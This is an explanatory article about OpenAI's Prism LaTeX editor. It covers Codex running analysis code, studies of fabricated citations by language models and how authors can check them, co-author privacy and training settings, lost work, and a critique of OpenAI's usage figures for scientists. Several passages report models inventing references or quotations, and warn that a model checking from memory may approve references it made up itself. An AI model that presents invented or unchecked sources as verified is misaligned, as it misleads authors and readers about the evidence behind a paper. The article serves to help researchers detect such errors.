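At launch, the model could edit the project's files, but OpenAI's list of features did not include running code, so an author would have had to run the SymPy script outside Prism. The model could also write a plotting script, but the author had to run it elsewhere and upload the image.

On March 4, 2026, Powell announced on X that OpenAI had brought Codex to Prism, writing that "now you can write, compute, analyze, and iterate all in one place". Neowin reported that the update let Prism run code, analyze data, make figures, and review its output and try again.

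Suppose an author has a file of plant measurements and wants a plot of the average growth under each treatment, with error bars. The work would go roughly like this:

1. Codex writes a plotting script and runs it. If the script stops with an error, Codex reads the message, fixes the script and runs it again.
2. It inspects the image and finds, for example, that the legend covers some of the data.
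3. It changes the script and makes the figure again.
4. It adds the figure to the paper, compiles it and checks the result. If the figure is too wide for the column, it goes back to step 3.

Zhang and colleagues tested a similar loop on TikZ figures with two small models. After each attempt, the model received either the compiler's error message or the rendered figure, and could revise its code up to six times. Qwen3.5-9B improved a lot in the first two rounds and only a little after that. Qwen3.5-4B hardly improved at all, probably because it couldn't make good use of the feedback. They did not test GPT-5.3, but it should benefit too because it is much more capable than either model.

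The loop fixes problems that show up in an error message or in the picture, but many mistakes in data analysis show up in neither. If some plants have a missing measurement and the script drops every incomplete row, the plot may look perfect even though it leaves out a third of the plants. The script might also plot standard errors when the caption says standard deviations, which makes the results look more precise than they are.

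Codex gives the author more to check, because figures and the numbers behind them could now come from a script the author has never read. When the assistant only edited documents, they usually came from the author's own analysis. An OpenAI spokesperson told Neowin that scientists would keep "full control over their work", but keeping that control takes some effort. The author should ask Codex to save the script in the project and to print how many rows it read and how many it used, then recalculate one of the plotted averages by hand. A saved script also lets a co-author remake the figure outside Prism.

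The update was also meant for long tasks. The spokesperson mentioned persistent sessions and large projects with many files, and Neowin mentioned better "memory compaction", which shortens the earlier parts of a long session so that the model has room to continue. This can lose details, so if an author said at the start that two of the plants were mislabeled, recording that in a project file is safer than relying on the chat.

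### Which model Prism used

The GPT-5.3 model that replaced GPT-5.2 Thinking in March may have been GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as combining GPT-5.2's reasoning with GPT-5.2-Codex's coding skills, for long tasks that involve research and tools. This description fits Prism's needs, but Neowin identified the model only as "GPT-5.3".

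It is unclear which model Prism used after its first five weeks. OpenAI's help page for Prism mentions only "frontier models", and the product page names ChatGPT and Codex without a version. Researchers were already testing GPT-5.6 by August, but neither page says whether Prism ever used it. The GPT-5.2 results therefore describe those five weeks, and the model authors used in the summer may have been considerably better at drawing.

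## Finding references and checking that they exist

Every work cited in a LaTeX paper needs an entry in the bibliography file, here called `refs.bib`:

```
@article{walters2023,
  author  = {Walters, W. H. and Wilder, E. I.},
  title   = {Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic
             citations generated by {ChatGPT}},
  journal = {Scientific Reports},
  year    = {2023},
  volume  = {13},
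  pages   = {14045}
}
```

The word after the first brace, `walters2023`, is the key that the author types in the text. Two lines near the end of the main file choose a reference style, here `plain`, and name the bibliography file:

```
Early chatbots invented many references~\cite{walters2023}.

\bibliographystyle{plain}
\bibliography{refs}
```

In the PDF, the sentence ends with a number such as "[1]", and the full reference appears in a list at the end.

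A citation prints as "[?]" when LaTeX has no finished reference for its key. A second program, usually BibTeX, has to find and format the entry, which it can't do if the author has misspelled the key or the document doesn't specify which file to read. OpenAI's help page describes a case in which the question marks remain even though the bibliography file and the commands both exist. Putting the two lines above in the main document, with the name in braces matching the file, has fixed this.

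LaTeX checks only that the key has an entry. It doesn't check that the work exists, so a fabricated citation compiles without a warning.

### Adding references in Prism

Prism can write bibliography entries for the author. The author can click a "Find literature" button or ask the assistant to add a bibliography and suggest related work the paper has missed. The assistant already has the manuscript, so the author doesn't need to describe the topic. It draws on sources such as arXiv, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Prism combines LaTeX editor, reference manager, and GPT-5.2 in one tool*.

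Authors who collect papers in Zotero, a free reference manager, can link their library to Prism and cite from it. This works only for individual libraries, so a group that shares a Zotero library has to copy the items into someone's own library or export them as a .bib file and upload that. The link can get stuck after a user changes accounts or access keys, and OpenAI's support staff then need the user's numeric Zotero ID to reset it.

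References from Zotero and references from the assistant have different risks. A Zotero entry usually comes from a publisher's page or a database, while the assistant may write an entry itself, one field at a time.

### Why models invent references

A language model without web search can't look up references, so it writes them from word patterns learned in training. It will probably reproduce a famous paper's reference, which appeared many times in its training data. For an obscure paper, it may have learned only the surrounding patterns, such as who writes with whom, which words are common in a field's titles, and how a journal's identifiers begin. Because references are very regular text, it can combine these patterns into one that looks right but matches no real paper.

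The errors fit this explanation. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages and asked models without web search to supply it. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was correct 97.1% of the time, but the author list was correct only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, usually the first author was right and the model had invented the others.

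GPT-5.5 gave a reference that was correct in every field in 48.1% of its responses. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, did so in 54.6%. The test was harder than ordinary use in that 50 of the 69 removed references were fabricated, so an ideal paper for those passages may not exist. But it was also easier, because any real paper counted, even an irrelevant one.

Most of the models almost never declined to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 declined in 52.1% of its responses, but 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated. An author can make it easier for the assistant to decline by asking it to write "citation needed" wherever it can't find a source.

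### What web search changes

With search, a model can open a paper's page and copy the details. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested how well this works. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and first authors of 931 real papers, turned search on, and asked for the BibTeX entries.

Only 50.9% of the entries were fully correct. That sounds worse than it is, because an entry failed if it lacked so much as an issue number. Of the individual fields, 83.6% were correct, 10.1% were missing and 1.8% were made up. The results for GPT-5 show where the trouble lies:

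| Papers | Fields correct | Entries fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 2010–2022 | 91.7% | 60.3% |
| Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | 81.4% | 42.7% |
| New, 2025–2026 | 56.9% | 23.0% |

GPT-5 consulted about twice as many sources for the new papers as for the famous ones and still did much worse on them. It seems to have relied on memory where it could. Search engines may also not have indexed the newest papers properly, although Gemini 3 Flash still got 83.4% of their fields right. Authors most need help with new papers, because they are most likely to have missed those.

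Other tests also found that search alone does not solve the problem. *GhostCite* (2026) found that between 14% and 95% of the citations from 13 models were invalid, and that online search had no consistent effect. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined web links instead of journal references. Across ten systems with search, 3–13% of the links led to pages that had probably never existed.

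All of these models are now several generations old, and the newest ones may be much better. Stanford researchers found that the newest models hardly ever invent references, according to Губайловский's article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* on the Russian site TechInsider. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) for November 28 had the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". These reports are hard to reconcile with the results from Topaz and colleagues, but their newest model dates from May and none of their models could search. If the improvement holds up in everyday use, most of what is left to check will be wrong details and unsupported claims.

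### How many reach reviewers and readers

Authors submitted many fabricated citations before Prism existed. The best-known counts come from GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software and so has a commercial interest in the problem. It screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and flagged 9,000 for people to check. The conference's chairs told *Nature* that around 1,000 manuscripts contained at least one flagged citation (Naddaf and Quill, 2026, *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*). They rejected the papers in which they found fabricated citations but would not say how many.

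A flagged reference may be real, so it still needs to be checked. In a review of computing-education papers, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 as fabricated after a deliberately cautious manual check.

In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues report about 100 confirmed fabricated citations at NeurIPS 2025, another leading AI conference. GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers with its own tool. The fabricated citations were in 51 papers, about 1% of those scanned, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. At least three reviewers had read each paper.

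Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated how many citations are fabricated by looking up the titles of 111 million references from three preprint servers and a collection of journal articles. Some real references don't match any database entry because of typos or obscure sources, so they counted only the increase in unmatched references over the level before ChatGPT. By August 2025, this excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv. Across all four collections, they estimated about 147,000 fabricated citations in 2025.

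Most of the affected papers had only a few bad references among many good ones, which suggests that their authors accepted references from a model without checking each one. Journals didn't catch many of the bad references. When Zhao and colleagues traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the fabricated citations were still there.

### The work does not exist

Naddaf and Quill print a reference that a model produced in a 2025 study. As a BibTeX entry, it would look like this:

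```
@article{schleider2022,
  author  = {Schleider, J. L. and Abel, M. R. and Weisz, J. R.},
  title   = {Single-session interventions for mental health:
             Current status and future directions},
  journal = {Annual Review of Clinical Psychology},
  year    = {2022},
  volume  = {18},
  pages   = {351--378},
  doi     = {10.1146/annurev-clinpsy-081219-102012}
}
```

The cited paper does not exist, even though its first author has published on this subject, the other two have written papers with her, and the volume number matches the year.

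The quickest check is to look up the DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to a paper. This one leads nowhere, although it starts the same way as real DOIs from the journal. A dead DOI doesn't prove that the paper is made up, because models also attach wrong DOIs to real papers. The next steps are to search for the exact title and then to check the journal's archive, here at page 351 of volume 18. If another article is on that page and the title appears nowhere, the author should delete the entry and reconsider the sentence that relied on it.

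A working identifier doesn't prove that a reference is correct. One model tested by Topaz and colleagues gave the exact title of a real study of fat tissue and heart disease, but the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. Authors therefore have to check that the title on the page that opens matches the one in the reference.

Software can do the first check of a long reference list. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a free online tool in which a model splits each citation into title, authors, venue and year. The tool looks for the closest matches in Semantic Scholar, a search service that covers more than 200 million papers. It scores each field separately, so the author can see why a citation was flagged. The tool may miss books, reports and papers in small journals, which need a manual search.

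Models can also use such tools themselves. When Rao and colleagues let GPT-5.1 test links and replace the bad ones, the share of its links that didn't work fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the same tests but kept proposing links that had already failed.

### The details are wrong

Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who hunts for fabricated papers, was surprised to learn from Google Scholar that a paper in a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, where he had never published it, and the DOI didn't lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had helped to find references and that the authors had checked them all, but that this corrupted one had got in by mistake during drafting. The journal corrected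 the reference in March 2026.

To catch this, the author has to open the record of the real work and compare it with the entry field by field. A search for Cabanac's title would have turned up a preprint with no journal. The whole author list is worth checking, not just the first name, since models without search make mistakes there most often. With search on, they made the most mistakes in issue numbers, DOIs and page numbers. Models can also confuse journals with similar names. One entry in the test by Rao and Callison-Burch had *JCO Oncology Practice* instead of the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*.

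Replacing a faulty entry is often easier than repairing it. Zotero can add a paper from its DOI or PubMed number, and the author can then cite it in Prism through the linked library. Rao and Callison-Burch automated this with a tool that fetches the official record without using a model. When the models revised their entries against those records, the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The tool worked best as a separate step after the search. Models that searched and fetched records in a single step improved less and introduced errors into more fields that had been correct.

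### The work does not support the sentence

Suppose an author writes:

```
ChatGPT gets fewer than half of its references
right~\cite{topaz2026}.
```

The study by Topaz and colleagues exists, and we can assume the entry has no errors. The abstract gives the figure of 48.1% for GPT-5.5. But according to the limitations section, the researchers tested the models without web search, which ChatGPT has. The study supports a narrower sentence, such as "Without web search, GPT-5.5 gave a fully correct reference in 48.1% of responses to biomedical passages."

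A database lookup can't find this error, and someone who reads only the abstract would miss it. The author has to find the passage behind the claim and read the text around it. The assistant can help by quoting the passage and naming its section, but the author should then search the PDF for the quoted words, because a model can invent a quotation.

On the launch podcast, Kevin Weil suggested using Prism to check before publication that all of a paper's references are real and up to date. He also imagined it generating references from the paper's topic. If the assistant both generates and checks references, it should open each work's record during the check, because if it works from memory it may approve references it made up.

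The Latent Space transcript also credits Weil with a warning about references the author hasn't read, "if you didn't read them, then you might as well not have them". The speaker then asks which GPT model Prism uses, so it may have been the host. Either way, the advice is good, and stricter than anything in OpenAI's documentation for Prism. On its product page, OpenAI presents citation management as a way to save time and doesn't mention checking the results, and its help page doesn't specify who should check them. Conferences and journals hold authors responsible for their references, whichever tool supplied them.

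## Co-authors, unpublished data and lost work

A group that writes in a cloud editor shares one copy of the paper, so nobody has to merge versions. On the day Prism came out, a Hacker News user called radioactivist recalled that academics in their field used to email each other files with names like `draft-new-FINAL-v4.tex`, and that Overleaf had mostly ended the habit. But the shared copy sits on a company's servers, so a group with an unpublished manuscript had to decide whether it trusted OpenAI to keep the text private and not lose it.

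### Who can read and edit a project

Prism sets no limit on the number of co-authors, and they see each other's edits and comments immediately. The project's owner can invite collaborators by email to edit the project, or create a link that lets anyone who has it read the project. Links cannot give editing access, a restriction OpenAI described in spring 2026 as deliberate.

Anyone who receives a view-only link or an emailed PDF can forward it. Unlike the PDF, a link to the project may also show drafts written after the author shared it, so links are best for papers that are about to become public anyway.

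If the invitation email doesn't arrive, the co-author has to log in with the exact address the owner invited, and the project should appear. OpenAI's ban on past members of Business and Enterprise workspaces could also shut out a co-author, so before moving the paper it was worth asking everyone whether they had belonged to one.

Many research groups keep their files in Git, a program that records every change and gives each member a full copy of the project with its history. Prism had no Git connection in spring 2026. OpenAI called adding one a high priority but does not appear to have released it before winding Prism down. A group could not sync a Prism project with GitHub or its university's Git server, so it had a copy outside Prism only if someone downloaded one.

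### Whether OpenAI trains on the manuscript

In the Hacker News discussion of the launch, the user sbszllr asked whether OpenAI was still collecting chats for training. If so, sbszllr wrote, some researchers would be uncomfortable using Prism for unpublished work, and others would not have permission to. Victor Powell wrote, in reply to another user's joke about OpenAI owning everyone's papers, that users fully control whether their data helps to improve the models.

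Prism accepted only personal accounts. By default, OpenAI can use content from these accounts to train its models until the user turns training off, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Training is off by default for Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces.

To turn training off, the user opens Settings in ChatGPT, selects Data controls and switches off "Improve the model for everyone". Users can also submit a "do not train on my content" request through OpenAI's privacy portal. OpenAI promises users control on Prism's help page but doesn't name either option there, so a careful author would use both.

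The best time to opt out of training is before importing anything. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI promises only that it won't train on new conversations after the user opts out. Deleting earlier conversations may not prevent their use for training either. Under its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI removes deleted personal data from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions that include data it has already de-identified and separated from the account after the user allowed training.

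Some material can still reach training by other routes:

- If a user rates a response with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out.
- OpenAI may use support conversations to improve its models if training is on. This matters because its advice for a stuck import is to send the project's .zip file to support.
- Codex has a separate setting, "Include environments", for training on additional context from the environments it works in. The main switch doesn't change it. OpenAI doesn't explain whether this setting applies to Codex inside Prism, so it is safest to turn that off as well.

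Each account has its own training setting, so co-authors on the same paper can have different settings. Suppose four authors turn training off and the fifth leaves it on. When the fifth asks the assistant to proofread the introduction, Prism gives the model all of the project's files, and the request comes from an account that allows training. OpenAI doesn't explain in its help pages whose setting applies in a shared project. The group should assume that one account with training on is enough to expose the paper, and ask everyone to check their settings.

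A language model seldom repeats a passage word for word if it saw it only once during training, so a rival is unlikely to get a draft by asking ChatGPT for it. One Hacker News user suspected that OpenAI wanted to collect research before publication and profit from the breakthroughs, but offered no evidence. A more ordinary problem is that the group may have promised a company or funder to keep the results confidential, and it can't check what a model has learned or remove it. OpenAI tries to reduce the personal information in its training data, which may protect a patient named in the text but wouldn't protect an unpublished theorem.

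### What OpenAI keeps, and where

Turning off training doesn't stop OpenAI from storing the text. Zero data retention comes closest to preventing storage. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers of its API, the service through which other software uses its models, that it does not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. Its staff can't review that content either.

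OpenAI says it keeps Prism logs "for a period after requests to improve the product", but doesn't say how long that period is or what the logs contain. The assistant can draw on the whole project, so even a request to fix one comma might leave much of the paper in those logs.

Zero data retention would have solved only part of the problem, because it covers what a user sends to the model but not the project itself, which a shared editor has to store so that co-authors can open it later. Some users went further and asked for a privacy mode in which OpenAI would store no text and no person would review it. OpenAI listed this as a planned feature but gave no date. In the meantime, a group could not rule out that an employee would read part of its manuscript.

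OpenAI's privacy policy for Europe also lets the company share personal data, which can include uploaded files, with its hosting and support companies, and with authorities when the law requires it. People other than the invited co-authors could therefore have access to a manuscript, though such terms are common for cloud services and don't make it public. In the same policy, OpenAI advises users to "take special care in deciding what information you provide".

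Users had also asked for EU-only storage, and OpenAI had no date for that either. OpenAI processes Europeans' personal data on servers outside the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, including in the United States. EU law allows such transfers under certain safeguards, and OpenAI relies on some of them, such as standard contract terms approved by the European Commission. However, a hospital's data agreement or an ethics committee's approval may require storage in the EU, in which case Prism can't be used even if the transfer would be legal.

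OpenAI offers regional storage to eligible API customers and to new ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers. But Prism never seems to have opened to those plans, so institutions that could get suitable terms for sensitive research could not use them with Prism.

### When work disappeared

Some users refreshed the page and found their projects missing from the list. OpenAI explained that this can happen when one of its providers has an outage, and that the projects should come back after another refresh. If they don't, its support staff can help recover them.

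Other users reopened a project and found that files were missing or had gone back to an earlier state. This was more serious because the project looked normal, so a co-author might keep writing in the old version. Prism had relied on an outside provider to save projects, and the provider could not keep up when usage suddenly rose. OpenAI moved saving to an internal system and added other safeguards. It has not named the provider, and its help page does not give the dates.

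OpenAI also began making backups about every ten minutes, so in principle a group should lose no more than ten minutes of work. But a backup can only copy text that has reached the server. If a browser loses its connection and the author types for another hour, the new text may exist only on that author's screen, and the backups from that hour will not include it.

The forum user maasir, who complained about missing diffs, compiled and saved a project after major changes to a document. The next day, the changes and the chat history were gone. A reply signed "Mark G." suggested that errors in a large set of changes might have made compiling or saving fail, even though the project appeared to have been saved. But maasir answered that this missed the main problem, because the work had been saved the night before and had then disappeared.

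Nobody in the thread established the cause, and it isn't clear whether the loss happened before or after the move to the internal system. One report can't show how common such losses were, but another user had also seen changes fail to save after major edits. The case also suggests that a successful compile is poor evidence that a project is safe. Prism compiles on its servers, so a new PDF shows that the compiler received the latest text, but not that Prism permanently stored it.

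Prism has a version history, but OpenAI says only that it "may" let a user restore an earlier version. If a document freezes and text disappears, OpenAI recommends downloading a .zip copy before trying anything else. If one co-author's browser still shows the missing text, that person should also copy it into a file on their own computer before reloading the page, which could replace the text with the server's older copy.

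### What to upload, and which copy to treat as the master

The privacy terms mattered little for a paper that would appear as a preprint within weeks. Its authors could turn off training, import the project and start writing, and their main risk was losing work.

If a manuscript is covered by a confidentiality agreement, the terms determine where it can be shared. Some agreements allow cloud services that protect the text adequately, while others name the approved systems or forbid sharing with any third party. Changing the training setting doesn't satisfy these stricter agreements, because OpenAI would still hold the files. If the agreement covers only part of the paper, such as a partner's measurements, the group could write the rest in Prism and add that part in a local copy.

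Identifiable patient data should have stayed out of Prism. In the United States, the health-privacy law HIPAA generally requires hospitals and other care providers to sign an agreement with any outside company that handles such data for them. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists the products for which the company offers such an agreement, including ChatGPT for Healthcare and a special version of ChatGPT Enterprise. Prism isn't on the list. The list dates from when OpenAI was already closing Prism, but it also omits the personal plans that gave access to Prism.

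Removing names is often not enough to protect patients' identities, because a rare diagnosis together with an age, a hospital and an admission date can identify a person. A table of averages for 200 patients is usually safe, and it will appear in the published paper anyway.

Raw data can also get into a project by accident. A LaTeX plot can read its points from a spreadsheet file, and if that file has one row per patient, uploading the plot's source means uploading the patients' records too. Uploading raw data became more tempting once Codex could analyze it inside Prism. It is safer to analyze patient data on a system the hospital has approved and upload only the finished image.

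In most countries, an inventor can't patent something that was already public on the filing date. The United States gives inventors a year to file after their own disclosure, but Europe has only narrow exceptions. Putting a draft in a private project doesn't publish it. A view-only link is riskier, because people can open it without having agreed to keep the contents secret. If someone posts the link on a public page, a rival could argue that the invention was public from then on. The simplest solution is to file the patent application before uploading the draft. A group that can't wait should leave the description of the invention out of the project and ask its university's patent office about the rest.

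The group should keep the master copy of everything it uploads outside Prism. This is easy for data, scripts and original figures, because the originals stay on the group's own storage and Prism gets copies. It is harder for the text, because while several people are editing, the newest version is always in Prism and any local copy is slightly out of date. A workable rule is for one co-author to download the project at the end of each working day and before the assistant makes any large edit. The group then treats the latest download that someone has checked as the master, and returns to it if anything in Prism looks wrong.

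Git makes the check quick, even without a connection to Prism. The co-author empties a local Git folder, except for the hidden `.git` directory that holds its history, unpacks the new download into it and runs:

```
git add -A
git diff --cached --stat
```

The second command lists the files that have changed since the last saved version, with the number of lines added and removed. If `methods.tex` has lost 200 lines and nobody remembers cutting them, the group has found the loss within a day. If everything looks right, `git commit -m "Prism, 14 May"` saves the new version. Emptying the folder first matters because a file that had vanished from Prism would otherwise remain from the previous download, and Git would not report it missing.

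IFLScience reported that a scientist named Bucher lost two years of academic work when he changed a data setting in ChatGPT, and that OpenAI told him it could not recover the work. OpenAI now states that turning off the training setting does not delete saved chats. It is still sensible to download anything important first, as it is with other cloud services.

A company can also close the service. On launch day, a Hacker News user called crazygringo hesitated to use Prism because it might not be around in a couple of years. It will have lasted just over eleven months when it closes. Groups that regularly downloaded their projects already have most of what they need, but not their comments, which Prism leaves out of the .zip file. If co-authors settle something important in a comment, one of them should copy it into the LaTeX source after a percent sign, so that every download includes it but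 the PDF doesn't show it.

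## What OpenAI's report on scientists' use of ChatGPT shows

The day before it launched Prism, OpenAI released figures on how much scientists already used ChatGPT. It gave them first to the news site Axios, which disclosed in *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) that it has a licensing agreement with OpenAI. In its report, *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026), OpenAI counts almost 8.4 million messages a week on advanced topics in science and mathematics, from roughly 1.3 million users.

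High usage figures helped OpenAI because it was about to offer a new product to scientists who use ChatGPT and was making several requests of the US government. The report ends with a list of these requests, which OpenAI had already sent to the White House science office. One is for a national program to give researchers at universities, national laboratories and nonprofits large-scale access to advanced AI, which OpenAI sells.

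### Which messages OpenAI counted

OpenAI randomly sampled anonymized ChatGPT conversations from January through December 2025. It counted research-oriented messages as advanced if answering them competently required graduate-level or research-level expertise.

The report doesn't give the sample size or explain who or what applied this definition. It was probably a model, since OpenAI used automated classifiers in a later study of scientists. The error rate matters a great deal because advanced messages are so rare. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. That is 17.5 billion a week, so only about one message in 2,000 was counted as advanced. If one ordinary message in 4,000 was misclassified as advanced, those mistakes would make up about half of the 8.4 million.

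The definition also classifies messages rather than the people who send them. OpenAI describes the senders as PhD candidates, postdocs, working researchers and faculty, but doesn't explain how it knows this. An engineer at a chip company or a retired teacher interested in dark matter can also ask a research-level question. A master's student's homework problem shouldn't count as "oriented toward research," but it can look much like a research problem.

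On the other hand, the count misses a lot of what scientists do. A biologist who asks ChatGPT to fix the grammar in a paper isn't asking for graduate-level expertise, so much of the work Prism was built for may fall outside the 8.4 million. OpenAI cites a UNESCO figure that about 0.1% of the world's people, or around 8 million, are scientists. Even if all 1.3 million users were scientists, they would be 16% of that number. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools in their work. The survey counted any tool and any use, which probably explains most of the gap between 16% and 58%.

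OpenAI reports that weekly ChatGPT messages about advanced science grew about 47% over 2025, from 5.7 million to nearly 8.4 million. ChatGPT's total use grew faster, with OpenAI announcing 400 million weekly users in February and 800 million in October. Advanced science was therefore probably a smaller share of ChatGPT's use at the end of the year than at the start.

### Messages per user

Dividing the messages by the users gives

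$$\frac{8.4 \text{ million messages}}{1.3 \text{ million users}} \approx 6.5 \text{ messages per user per week,}$$

or slightly less than one a day.

The figure of 6.5 messages a week seems low next to OpenAI's other figures. The company reports that these users send roughly 3.5 times as many messages as typical users and nearly 12 times as many about coding. They also ask for an overview of a topic nine times a week, compared with 1.5 times for typical users. Those requests alone exceed 6.5 a week, so these comparisons must include all the messages these users send, not only those about advanced science.

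In mid-2025, ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 25 each per week. Three and a half times that gives a rough total of 88 a week for someone who uses it for advanced science or mathematics, of which 6.5, or one in 13 or 14, were on those subjects. The estimate could be well off, because the inputs come from different months and OpenAI doesn't define its baseline. But it suggests that these people use ChatGPT heavily for many purposes and ask it one hard scientific question on most days.

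Computer science, data science and AI had the most use, according to Axios. In mathematics, the most popular topic seems to have been structural equation modeling, a statistical method that psychologists and other social scientists use to test how several variables affect each other. "Advanced mathematics" in these figures therefore includes a good deal of applied statistics.

Axios also reported that writing and communication was the most common task and that analysis and calculation had the smallest share. This was the report's most encouraging finding for Prism, but it's a little surprising, because OpenAI's own summary of the research tasks lists coding, data analysis, mathematical reasoning and literature review, but not writing.

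None of these numbers measure how much ChatGPT helps scientists. A user who has to correct the model four times sends five messages instead of one, and a wrong answer that nobody notices counts the same as a right one.

### The case studies

OpenAI adds three success stories to the figures, and all of them have ties to the company.

The first is about Ernest Ryu, a mathematician who works on optimization. He chose an open problem about Nesterov acceleration, a 1983 method for finding the lowest point of a function. Plain gradient descent repeatedly steps downhill. Nesterov's method also carries over some momentum from the previous step, which gets it down faster. Mathematicians already knew that the function's value approaches its minimum under this method. But a function can have a flat bottom with many lowest points, and nobody had proved that the method settles on one of them rather than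 drifting along the bottom.

Ryu worked on this with ChatGPT from 8 p.m. to midnight on three consecutive evenings. The model's first proof contained a calculation mistake. He corrected it, kept the valid steps in a growing prompt, dropped the failed attempts and steered the model toward other approaches. One of them worked on the third night. He checked the resulting proof more than three times and had a student verify it. That proof covered an idealized version of the algorithm with infinitely small steps, and the model then adapted it to the real algorithm from a single prompt.

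Ryu estimated that ChatGPT helped him try out and discard ideas three to ten times faster. Nobody can check this estimate, because he didn't also solve the problem without it, but the proof is a real result. He has since joined OpenAI, where he works on making its models better at mathematics.

Alex Lupsasca, whose paper OpenAI used in the Prism demonstration, had worked for months to derive hidden symmetries of an equation for how black holes respond to tides. He gave the equation to GPT-5 Pro with little guidance, and it returned the same symmetries after about 18 minutes. Because this was a rediscovery, Lupsasca knew there was something to find and could recognize it, which a physicist with an open question can't do. He joined OpenAI too.

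New results in physics came later. In February 2026, OpenAI's science group published work on a scattering amplitude, which physicists use to calculate how likely each outcome of a particle collision is. The physicists had long expressions for the amplitude, and the model found a simple general formula. Anthropic (2026), a competitor of OpenAI, called this a useful ability but pointed out that the main result was that the amplitude isn't zero, which would have been interesting even without the formula. In November, OpenAI announced on its *Science* news page that GPT-6 Astra had helped to develop a detailed proof from an idea for defining the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles, on a grid of points.

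For the third case, OpenAI built a special model trained on protein sequences and structures, so the case has little to do with ChatGPT. Retro Biosciences, a company that works on aging, wanted better versions of four proteins that can turn adult cells back into stem cells. The model generated thousands of variants. Retro filtered them down to a few hundred, put them into human skin cells and waited 10 to 14 days to see which cells changed. For some of the proteins, about half of the variants worked better than the natural version.

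That is a high success rate, but Weil had already used this example when he announced OpenAI for Science in September 2025, and it isn't evidence about the 1.3 million people who use the ordinary chatbot. OpenAI was also not a neutral judge of Retro's progress. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, disclosed in 2023 that he had invested $180 million in the company. It is far too early for a treatment, since OpenAI itself notes that a new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to go from target discovery to approval in the United States. *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), from Stanford HAI, describes the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries as short.

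### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős left hundreds of open math problems, ranging from easy to very hard. In October 2025, Weil wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found existing papers that solved the ten problems. Weil deleted the post.

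The search was useful, since even the person who kept the list had missed those papers. But the head of OpenAI's science group had publicly confused finding a proof with inventing one, which is a very different achievement.

OpenAI had better evidence three months later. Its January report lists problems 281, 728 and 729 as proved, and 397 as disproved, with the help of GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language. Aristotle, another company's model, then translated it into Lean and fixed the gaps the translation exposed. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, validated the solutions.

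A Lean check wouldn't have caught Weil's mistake, because a correct proof can still repeat one that somebody has already published. A claim that a problem was open therefore still needs a literature search.

In January, OpenAI wrote that its models could not invent entirely new kinds of mathematics, and reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 31% of the hardest problems on FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-style questions. Weil was bolder, predicting that 2026 would be for AI in science what 2025 had been for AI in software engineering, according to The Decoder.

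He was right about mathematics. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that by September, AI had solved several open problems and academics were accusing AI companies of scooping them. Weil's claim about the ten problems was false when he made it, but less than a year later such a claim was no longer far-fetched.

Progress in biology and chemistry was much slower. A computer can check a proof against formal rules, but to check a prediction about a protein, someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system.

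### Two later surveys

In two studies from the autumn of 2026, researchers asked scientists what they got out of AI, which OpenAI had not done in January. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) came from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) came from OpenAI.

| | Codreanu and colleagues (Google) | Liao, Shan and Chatterji (OpenAI) |
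|---|---|---|
| Survey | 637 scientists in the US and UK | 251 scientists |
| Where they came from | Online survey panels | A program that gives academics free ChatGPT access |
| Usage data | About 15 million Gemini interactions of all kinds | 580,186 scientific messages from 1,819 people in the program |
| Period of usage data | Two weeks in April 2026 | August 20 to September 22, 2026 |
| Estimated benefit | Nearly seven hours saved per week | The same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI |

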